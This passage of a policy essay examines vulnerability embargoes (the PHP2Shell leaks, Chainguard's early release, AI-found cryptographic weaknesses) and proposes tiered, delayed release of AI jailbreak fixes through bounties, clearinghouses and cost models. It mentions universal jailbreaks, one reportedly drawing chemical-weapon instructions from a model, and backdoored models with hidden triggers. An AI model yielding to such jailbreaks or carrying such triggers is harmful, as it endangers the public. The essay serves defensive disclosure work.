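At least one of these leaks was an honest mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes an apology from a person who posted the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News. This person wanted to warn others who follow PHP's regular release schedule that the next update was urgent, and didn't know about any embargo. Other users were leaking the news too. An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it, and they can't control what happens once the news reaches someone else.

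Attackers could learn little from the numbers alone that the Foundation wasn't about to announce. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reproduces the Foundation's official warning, which also disclosed that two critical flaws existed and when the fix would arrive. The warning helped administrators prepare to update, and many took their websites offline until they had the patch. But it also told attackers where to look, just as a rumor had with the OCaml flaw.

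Calif's video revealed more. The company published it by mistake and soon deleted it, but copies spread. The Foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit. It monitored several of these attempts that evening and found none that worked. Dusch checked several of the successes claimed on social media and found that they worked only against a specially modified server image.

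### The dispute over Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, which supplies secure server images, received the patch under embargo but published images containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the company's defense and the Foundation's reply.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says one of the original researchers told his company on October 16 that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model, which it gave a basic prompt asking for serious PHP flaws. It received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes. By the evening of October 20, Lorenc says, several other security companies had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. He decided to publish the fixed images for everyone, not only Chainguard's customers.

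Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that "there were no confirmed exploits" and that companies had reported only attempts to probe and attack servers. He also says that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately. Barnes points out that neither man says exactly who heard from Chainguard, or when.

Both sides accepted that attacks could justify an early release. In its warning, the PHP team reserved the right to publish sooner if evidence of active exploitation appeared. They disagreed about whether probing counts as exploitation and whether one company can decide for everyone. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first sign of it would never last. That seems right as a general rule. Close to 100 vendors were working toward the same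 release, and if each could decide alone, the release date would depend on whichever vendor was most worried.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm* (Greig, 2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the fix in binary form while other users waited. Six hours may have been enough time to do damage, since the attacker in the PaperCut campaign needed less than four to get from a patch to a victim's server. But nobody has shown that an attacker used Chainguard's images to do this.

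Lorenc's best argument is that his company found the flaw easily. If a basic prompt was enough, attackers could have found it too, and waiting for the official release protected users less than the Foundation assumed. But Chainguard knew that something serious was coming in PHP. An attacker without that tip would have had to pick PHP from thousands of projects.

### Did the early attacks work?

Someone tried to exploit the flaws before any of the known leaks. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt on October 17, three days before the CVE numbers circulated. It came through a commercial service that hides users' addresses. Amazon doesn't know how the sender learned about the flaws.

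The sender may have heard about them from someone inside the embargo, or found them independently, as Calif and OpenAI had done on the same day in August. A security company could also have been testing for vulnerable servers, although a hidden address makes this harder to check. If the sender found the flaw independently, stricter secrecy among the vendors would have made no difference.

More attempts followed in the hours before the patch, and they varied enough for Amazon to suspect more than one sender. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's honeypots received their first request resembling an exploit at 21:57 UTC on October 20. That was about two hours after Calif's video appeared, but the timing doesn't prove that the video prompted the request.

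The argument between Lorenc and Adermann remains unsettled. Amazon couldn't tell whether the early attempts would have worked on a real server, and OffSeq's honeypots only imitate vulnerable systems, so no attack on them can succeed. Lorenc was right that people were trying to exploit the flaws before the patch, but there is no public evidence that anyone succeeded. Later data make early success seem less likely. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors between October 21 and 28. Only two succeeded, both from the same address, and the first was on October 28, a week after the patch. Many of the other attempts may have reached sensors that weren't vulnerable, so these counts are a poor guide to the success rate against real servers. But if a reliable exploit had been circulating before the patch, GreyNoise would probably have seen a success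 sooner.

The official release had a much clearer effect on the number of attempts. Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. By late that evening, the total had reached millions. This fits the older studies in which attacks increased after disclosure, but attempts don't always succeed. A day after the patch, the security company Defiant had found no confirmed compromise among the more than five million WordPress sites it protects.

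Successful attacks did follow. Corvin (2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*) reported on October 28 that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries, and had breached a network with ties to the US government. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* says the outcome was much better than people had feared when hundreds of websites went offline.

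The embargo probably helped, because most users could get a packaged fix as soon as the details came out. Firewall rules, websites that went offline and the difficulty of writing a reliable exploit probably helped too, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The danger continued after the release. Cisco's Talos research team estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on November 19, one of which existed because the PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

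### Who can be trusted with an early warning

The PHP team and its partners kept the flaw out of public view for ten weeks, even though close to 100 vendors eventually knew about it. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judges that they "almost pulled it off". The known leaks came at the end, when many organizations had the patch and people outside the group had begun to hear about it. The team lost a day of preparation as a result, but there is no evidence that the leaks caused a mass attack.

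Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives selected security companies details of flaws before it releases patches, so they can prepare to detect attacks. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from the program had helped Chinese hackers exploit flaws in its SharePoint software. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, a member of the program, told Reuters that members had received warnings on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7, the day before it released patches.

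Childs thought a leak from the program was the most likely explanation. The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, and other people could have found the flaws independently. The July 8 patches were also incomplete, and attackers soon got around them, so a leak can't explain all the later damage.

In August 2025, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had restricted the program for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Microsoft would send these companies a more general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, and only when it released the patch. Microsoft didn't say what its investigation had found. The change reduces the risk of a leak, but those companies can no longer prepare their customers' defenses before the patch comes out.

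A company that joins an embargo may still be legally required to share the information with its government, which makes its promise of secrecy less useful.

AI developers could often share the secret with a much smaller group. If a jailbreak works on three companies' closed models and each company has the same 1% risk of leaking, the secret would hold about 97% of the time, and the companies wouldn't need to give their fixes to distributors. If the same jailbreak works on a popular open model, an embargo covering everyone who hosts that model would be much more like the PHP case.

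### Delay with no deadline

The 2024 flaw shows a different risk of secrecy. As far as anyone knows, it never leaked, but users remained exposed for about two years while the team failed to agree on a fix. The team had found the flaw on its own, so no outside researcher was waiting to publish. After Calif and OpenAI reported how serious the flaw was, the project produced a fix in about ten weeks.

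This resembles Schneier's complaint that companies neglect flaws nobody else knows about, although the PHP team's reasons were more sympathetic. Few of its people understood the relevant code, the work involved technical trade-offs, and there was no known attack. A deadline might not have solved those problems. If the team had been forced to publish in 2024, it would have described a possible weakness with no fix, and someone might have found the attack that the team couldn't. The team also had more staff and money by 2026, so the proof of an attack may not fully explain why it finished the work much faster.

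The delay does show that a flaw can become more dangerous while it stays secret. In 2024, nobody knew how to turn the memory problem into an attack. By August 2026, Calif could report one within two weeks of starting its audit, and two months later Chainguard could find the flaw overnight. A decision to wait that seemed reasonable in 2024 should have been reviewed as AI tools improved. The Foundation now lets its security team decide by majority, and says a serious flaw delayed by difficult trade-offs would reach its leadership much sooner.

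A short deadline can also force disclosure before a patch is ready. PHP's repair took 71 days from the first reports in August to the release. That is within Project Zero's current 90-day limit, but longer than CERT/CC's usual 45 days or the 30 days that Project Zero plans to allow from 2028. Under a strict 30-day rule, the details would have come out on September 10, almost six weeks before the patch. A developer that holds back a remediation record has an easier decision, because the fix already exists. The developer can set a publication date when it decides to wait, and require a specific reason for any extension.

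### Cryptographic flaws before and after deployment

How long a secret must last depends heavily on how many people use the flawed system. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

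Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic had no users to protect and little reason to wait. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Keeping the attack secret would mainly have increased the chance that a weak method became a standard.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a much harder decision a few months later. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier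 than they had intended.

A weakness in widely used cryptography is close to the strongest case for secrecy. Cryptography is built into browsers, banking systems and devices that people rarely update, and replacing a widely used algorithm usually takes years. Publishing the attack methods now would help attackers throughout that time. Organizations can start moving to the newer standards without knowing how the attacks work, so secrecy hurts defenders less than it would if they needed those details to build a fix.

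Even so, some information has already come out. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both statements help the public judge the danger, but they also narrow down where a capable attacker might look. The OCaml and PHP cases suggest taking such hints seriously, although finding a new mathematical attack is usually much harder than finding a coding mistake.

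The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). But she opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research and limit further work to a small team. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, but they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

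The joint statement supports Goldwasser's point, since two competing companies separately made discoveries of this kind at about the same time. They used unreleased models, which gives them a lead over everyone who depends on public ones, but that lead may be short. On the available estimates, the best open models trail the best public closed models by only about three to seven months. Even if other groups needed two years to repeat the work, many systems would probably still be using the old algorithms then.

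## Tiered and delayed release of remediation records

The PHP case suggests that a large group can keep a flaw mostly quiet for weeks. But the fourth premise of the argument for secrecy also requires that withholding a fix prevents more harm than it causes. The harm falls mainly on developers who have the same weakness and no fix. Peng and colleagues could block most variants of a jailbreak after seeing one example, so a developer who never receives that example may stay exposed much longer than necessary.

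Nobody seems to have measured the harm from keeping remediation records secret, in attacks or in money. It depends heavily on who still receives them, because a developer can keep a record from the public and send it to other developers. Tiered release gives different readers different amounts of detail. Delayed release publishes the details only after a set time or once enough systems are protected. A developer can combine the two and treat each field of a record differently.

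### Who hears about a jailbreak today

OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats the company's biology safeguards. The program used to be temporary, but since July 2026 it has been ongoing and private. Researchers apply to join, and those accepted must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). In the earlier version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications."

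Anthropic runs a similar bounty program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote Anthropic's rule that participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. They also think both companies' agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. If the agreements forbid this, they keep the most widely useful findings from developers who could use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from looser terms, but the wording they quote supports their complaint.

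Anthropic sets deadlines for publishing flaws in other organizations' software, but that policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, doesn't generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Anthropic's public bounty for ordinary security flaws, which excludes jailbreaks, has no fixed publication deadline either. Under the May 2026 terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

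Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it set up after the Fable 5 suspension, is much more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open here because of outside pressure, not because the risk is smaller. Another possible reason is that developers can still patch a software flaw that a jailbreak exposes, but there is no comparable fix for instructions for a biological weapon. That is a good reason to keep the model's harmful answers secret permanently, but a weaker reason to withhold how a jailbreak worked after every affected developer has blocked it.

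Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, where they have such programs at all. Google says it does so because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and the research on rapid response supports them. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe the technique. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

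Anthropic also provides contact addresses, one for jailbreak reports under its security bounty and another on its voluntary commitments page. An address is better than nothing, but researchers who use one don't know when they may publish or whether the company will answer.

Developers can also tell each other about their defenses. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to share significant risks and the measures that reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is probably the closest thing to a private channel for verified defenses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a fix at one company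 reaches the others.

Governments are another group of early readers. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It made no similar promise to competitors in that announcement, although they are the ones who could install the fix. Anthropic has loosened other rules, though. Quartz (2026) reported in May that companies in Project Glasswing, which had previously kept the software flaws they found inside the program, could now share them with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

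### What FLARE-AI adds

The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed are less secretive than the bounties. Three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Six both allow disclosure and coordinate, including CERT/CC and Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty program that accepts reports of flaws in any company's AI.

Those counts make the situation for jailbreaks look better than it is. For example, the survey credits Google's vulnerability program with both public disclosure and coordination, but Google sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels. The survey also records what each system allows, but in practice the organizations that receive reports rarely pass them on.

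Their own tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to get one report to everyone who needs it. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the answers so far. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

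FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file. It suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and the person filing the report chooses among dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which matters because a database of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

Security researchers tried early versions of the tool on flaws they had already found, and the designers revised the parts that confused them. There are no results yet on whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also sends reports of flaws, not fixes. The same routing could work for both, but a developer would still have to decide what to send and to whom.

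### The clearinghouse proposals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, published in August 2026, would make those decisions less dependent on each company. They ask developers to narrow their NDAs immediately. The NDAs could still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments about a flaw, along with any other company whose model has it. Developers would accept reports all year and publish their severity criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply.

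In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would check who is submitting a jailbreak, rate its severity with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the companies reasonable time to fix the jailbreak. The clearinghouse could also hold shared data for training classifiers, so companies could use each other's examples without publishing them. After the embargo, researchers could publish with credit, and the clearinghouse would report how often it sees jailbreaks, how serious they are, and how long each model takes to get a fix.

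CERT/CC already does most of this for software, so the plan is not especially speculative. Getting companies to join is harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but a company that ignores emails about chemical weapons may also ignore a clearinghouse.

The US government now has a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the order's instructions for it don't mention jailbreaks. President Trump's executive order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with other agencies. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches.

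The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate the handling of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, in July and announced that it had begun to receive reports of flaws. The administration hadn't yet said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle mostly coordinates and can't simply order a company to fix something. By September, three departments and agencies managed it together, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. It discloses flaws through a platform from the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, and it doesn't replace existing disclosure programs.

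Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the clearinghouse also needs companies to trust it with what they find. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need the same trust and would probably have a harder time earning it, because a list of working jailbreaks also records a company's failures.

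### Legal duties to report

A few laws require some reporting, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The response team normally passes the warning to other countries where the product is available, but it can delay this on security grounds.

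From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about flaws they have fixed. In justified cases, they may wait until users have had the chance to install the patch. This is a sensible form of delayed release because the wait doesn't last until every user has installed it.

The Act probably doesn't cover most jailbreaks. It counts a flaw as actively exploited when an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. That definition fits hijacking a company's AI agent better than coaxing a chemistry answer out of a chatbot. Many chatbots are also online services rather than products that customers install. Under the separate AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office, but a jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone is harmed may not qualify. Neither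 law requires developers to share their fixes with competitors.

The law can also discourage companies from keeping records at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company's written record of a risk might help someone prove negligence. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that share threat information and defensive measures with each other or the government. The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it, and Wiley Rein advised companies to consider contracts as a fallback. It is unclear whether a set of jailbreak prompts would have counted as threat information under the act.

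### When to release a field

A developer deciding whether to publish a field now or later can compare two amounts:

- Loss prevented = systems that gain protection sooner × days gained × daily loss at each
- Loss added = systems still exposed × days they remain exposed × extra daily loss at each

The developer should publish a field of a remediation record if doing so prevents more loss than it causes. The extra daily loss from publishing depends on how much the field adds to attackers' capabilities, so it is close to zero when they already have the information.

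Suppose one developer has blocked a jailbreak that also works on two competitors' closed models. The numbers in this example are invented. A few attackers know the jailbreak and cause $10,000 of harm a day through each competitor's model. If the jailbreak became widely known, that figure would rise to $100,000. Each competitor would need 30 days to discover and fix the problem on its own, or five days if it had examples of the attack.

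| What the developer does | Days until both competitors have a fix | Daily loss at each | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | 30 | $10,000 | $600,000 |
| Publishes the test results and kind of filter | 20 | $11,000 | $440,000 |
| Publishes the examples | 5 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sends the examples to the competitors only | 5 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Publishing the examples would prevent $500,000 of harm (2 × 25 × $10,000) but add $900,000 (2 × 5 × $90,000), so the developer shouldn't publish them. Publishing only the test results and the kind of filter is better than saying nothing, even though it helps attackers slightly. Sending the examples privately is much better than either. This would still be better than saying nothing even with a 50% chance that somebody leaked them at once, since the expected loss would be $550,000.

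The result depends on the invented numbers. If wide knowledge of the jailbreak raised the daily harm only to $50,000, publishing the examples would cost $500,000 in total and would also be better than publishing nothing.

The table assumes that a fix stops every attack. If the competitors' filters stopped only 88%, publishing the examples on day five would still add 2 × 0.12 × $90,000 = $21,600 of harm a day until attackers would have learned the technique on their own. A developer may therefore have good reason to publish nearly everything else but keep the examples private long after everyone has installed the fix.

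The answer is less comfortable for an open model. In the case from the section on open weights, 400 of 1,000 deployments update and 600 never do. Suppose the operators of 100 old copies could use the examples to build their own filter, while the other 500 would do nothing. Each exposed copy loses $10 a day while few attackers know the jailbreak and $30 once many do.

If few attackers know it, publishing the examples now instead of in 30 days prevents $30,000 of harm (100 × 30 × $10) and adds $300,000 (500 × 30 × $20), so the developer should wait. But the 500 copies will be unchanged after 30 days, so the same calculation would justify another delay each time.

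The case for waiting weakens as it becomes more likely that attackers have found the jailbreak on their own. Once many know it, publication adds no harm, and the 100 filters prevent $90,000 of harm every 30 days. With these numbers, the developer should publish when the chance that the jailbreak is still little known falls below 25%. If that chance starts at 100% and drops by 30% each month, it reaches 24% after four months. If it drops by only 10% a month, the wait is 14 months. For open models, the rate at which people rediscover jailbreaks is unknown, and it seems to matter more than almost anything else in the calculation.

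### The pressure of a deadline

The calculation treats the competitors' speed as fixed, but a developer may work faster if it knows that publication is coming. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled this for software in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body decides how long a flaw will stay secret, and the vendor then decides how quickly to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, while customers bear much of the harm from a late patch, so the vendor tends to patch later than would be best for everyone.

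A public body can push a vendor to patch sooner by shortening the period of secrecy, because attacks after disclosure would hurt the vendor too. A longer period doesn't always lead to a better patch. But the public body also has to weigh the harm to users if the details come out before the patch. Sometimes the best policy is one that makes the patch and the disclosure coincide.

For a verified defense, the vendor in this model is a developer that has the same weakness and hasn't adopted the fix. In the closed example, each competitor took five days once it had the attack examples. A company that expects the details to stay private forever might take five months. Private sharing without a publication date could therefore lose much of its advantage, especially with companies that have ignored earlier reports.

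Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves before a patch exists, for example by turning off a feature. This makes earlier disclosure more attractive, but earlier disclosure can leave users who can't protect themselves worse off, because attackers are better informed. The same split exists between the 100 operators with their own filters and the 500 without.

### Which readers get which fields

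The schedule below applies the decision rule to a record for a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. The record has three groups of readers, including partners and testers. Partners are the affected developers and the large hosting services. Testers are outside researchers and government evaluators whom the developer or a clearinghouse has vetted.

| Field | First readers | When the public gets it |
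| --- | --- | --- |
| Record number, date and planned publication date | Everyone | At once |
| Block rate, false-positive rate, number of trials and type of testers | Everyone | At once |
| Kind of defense | Everyone | At once, unless the defense depends on secrecy |
| Attack class and reproduction rate | Partners and testers | When the main partners have a fix, or on day 30 |
| Affected models | Partners and testers | When each has a fix, or on day 30 |
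| Attack examples | Partners and testers | When they are already public or give attackers no capability gain |
| Training data and exact rules | Partners who agree to protect them | After a yearly review, if at all |
| Classifier weights | Testers | No planned date |

The thirty-day delay is a judgment call. Sangfor needs about a day to retrain its classifier, so a month should be enough for a well-run closed service to deploy a fix, even if it has to test the fix on several models. A month is also short compared with the three to seven months that open models lag behind closed ones.

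The public gets the test results early because they help other developers decide whether a kind of defense is worth building, while attackers gain little from them. It gets the attack class later because, as the OCaml case showed, a capable attacker may need only a hint. If the jailbreak is already on public forums, there is reason to delay only the data and weights.

The schedule gives each record a number, which raises the question of what the number should refer to. Software flaws have CVE numbers, which some people want to extend to AI models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is usually the wrong unit. CVE numbers track separate, fixable weaknesses, but a model that answers a jailbreak prompt is working as its training made it work, and nearly every other model is open to the same family of attacks. In NVIDIA's view, the fault lies with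 the application that let the prompt through. It compares this to a website that passes an attacker's commands to its database, where the owner has to fix the website because the database is working as designed.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that it misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. The damage is then in a particular file, and an identifying number would help people find and replace it.

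This is a good argument against giving every model its own number for every jailbreak. One jailbreak that works on ten models would produce ten entries, each naming a target. Using one number for the attack and its fix, with the models listed underneath, would avoid the repetition and let the developer keep the list private for a month. But NVIDIA's test is whether a number would help users identify and fix the problem, and for open models it sometimes would. If a developer retrains a model to resist a jailbreak and releases a new version, people who run the old one need to know which version they have. The record should name exact versions, even if the number is assigned to the attack and its fix.

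### Fixed dates and adoption thresholds

A record can become public on a fixed date or when enough systems have the fix. Waiting for enough systems seems better suited to the purpose of the delay, which is to protect people. In practice it has a serious weakness, because the slowest company controls the release date.

Suppose three companies share a weakness. The first handles 50% of all requests to the affected models, the second 35% and the third 15%. The first has a fix on day 4, and the third never installs one.

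| Rule for publishing | If the second company has a fix on day 12 | If the second company never does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| When 80% of requests have protection | Day 12 | Never |
| Whichever comes first | Day 12 | Day 30 |

The combined rule leads to early publication when companies act quickly and still puts pressure on the second company if it is slow. But it exposes the third company's users on day 12, which may be hard on them if the company is small and has legitimate reasons for being slow. A 90% threshold would protect those users until day 30.

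A threshold also needs data. Developers of closed models know when they installed a fix, but outsiders have to trust them or test the model. No one can count the private copies of an open model, so a threshold there would have to use something measurable, such as the share of large hosting services that have updated. A fixed date needs no data, which is probably why software disclosure policies mostly rely on one.

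### Leaks, small developers and hidden failures

People inside an embargo sometimes leak, as the SharePoint and PHP cases suggest. In the closed example, private sharing could be worthwhile even at a high risk of a leak, because silence also did harm. Sharing becomes harder to justify as the group grows, because later partners usually have fewer users to protect. A clearinghouse that rates jailbreaks or hosts training data must also store them, which creates a risk that FLARE-AI avoids by keeping no copies.

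Keeping the group small shuts out small developers. They aren't likely to belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Longpre and colleagues concede that even FLARE-AI may favor large organizations that can afford to connect their systems to it. Small developers also have the fewest people who could work out a fix alone. The clearinghouse could include them without handing out more copies of the attack by testing their models itself and reporting only how many attempts succeeded. The developers could then build a filter from the published description and ask for another test.

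Companies might also use the private tier to hide embarrassing results. Today they rate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to give low ratings. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale may add to this temptation because confidentiality lowers the discoverability score, so a company could get a lower severity rating by having a jailbreak's finder sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and published statistics would include these overrides.

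Statistics can show a lot about a company's performance without helping attackers. Anthropic (2026) already publishes a dashboard summarizing the software flaws its models have found in open-source projects, while the details stay private until the maintainers have had time to release a fix. A similar page for jailbreaks could show how many reports a company received, how long each fix took and how many are overdue. SpaceXAI's failure to answer Barton-Cooper would then count against it publicly. But the figures would have to come from a clearinghouse or another outsider, because a company that ignores reports can also leave them out of its own totals.

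The remaining danger is that the delay never ends, as can happen under Anthropic's weapons bounty. Setting a publication date at the start guards against this better if the date and the record's number are public, because outsiders can then see when a record is overdue and ask why. Nobody outside the PHP team could do that with the flaw the team noticed in 2024.
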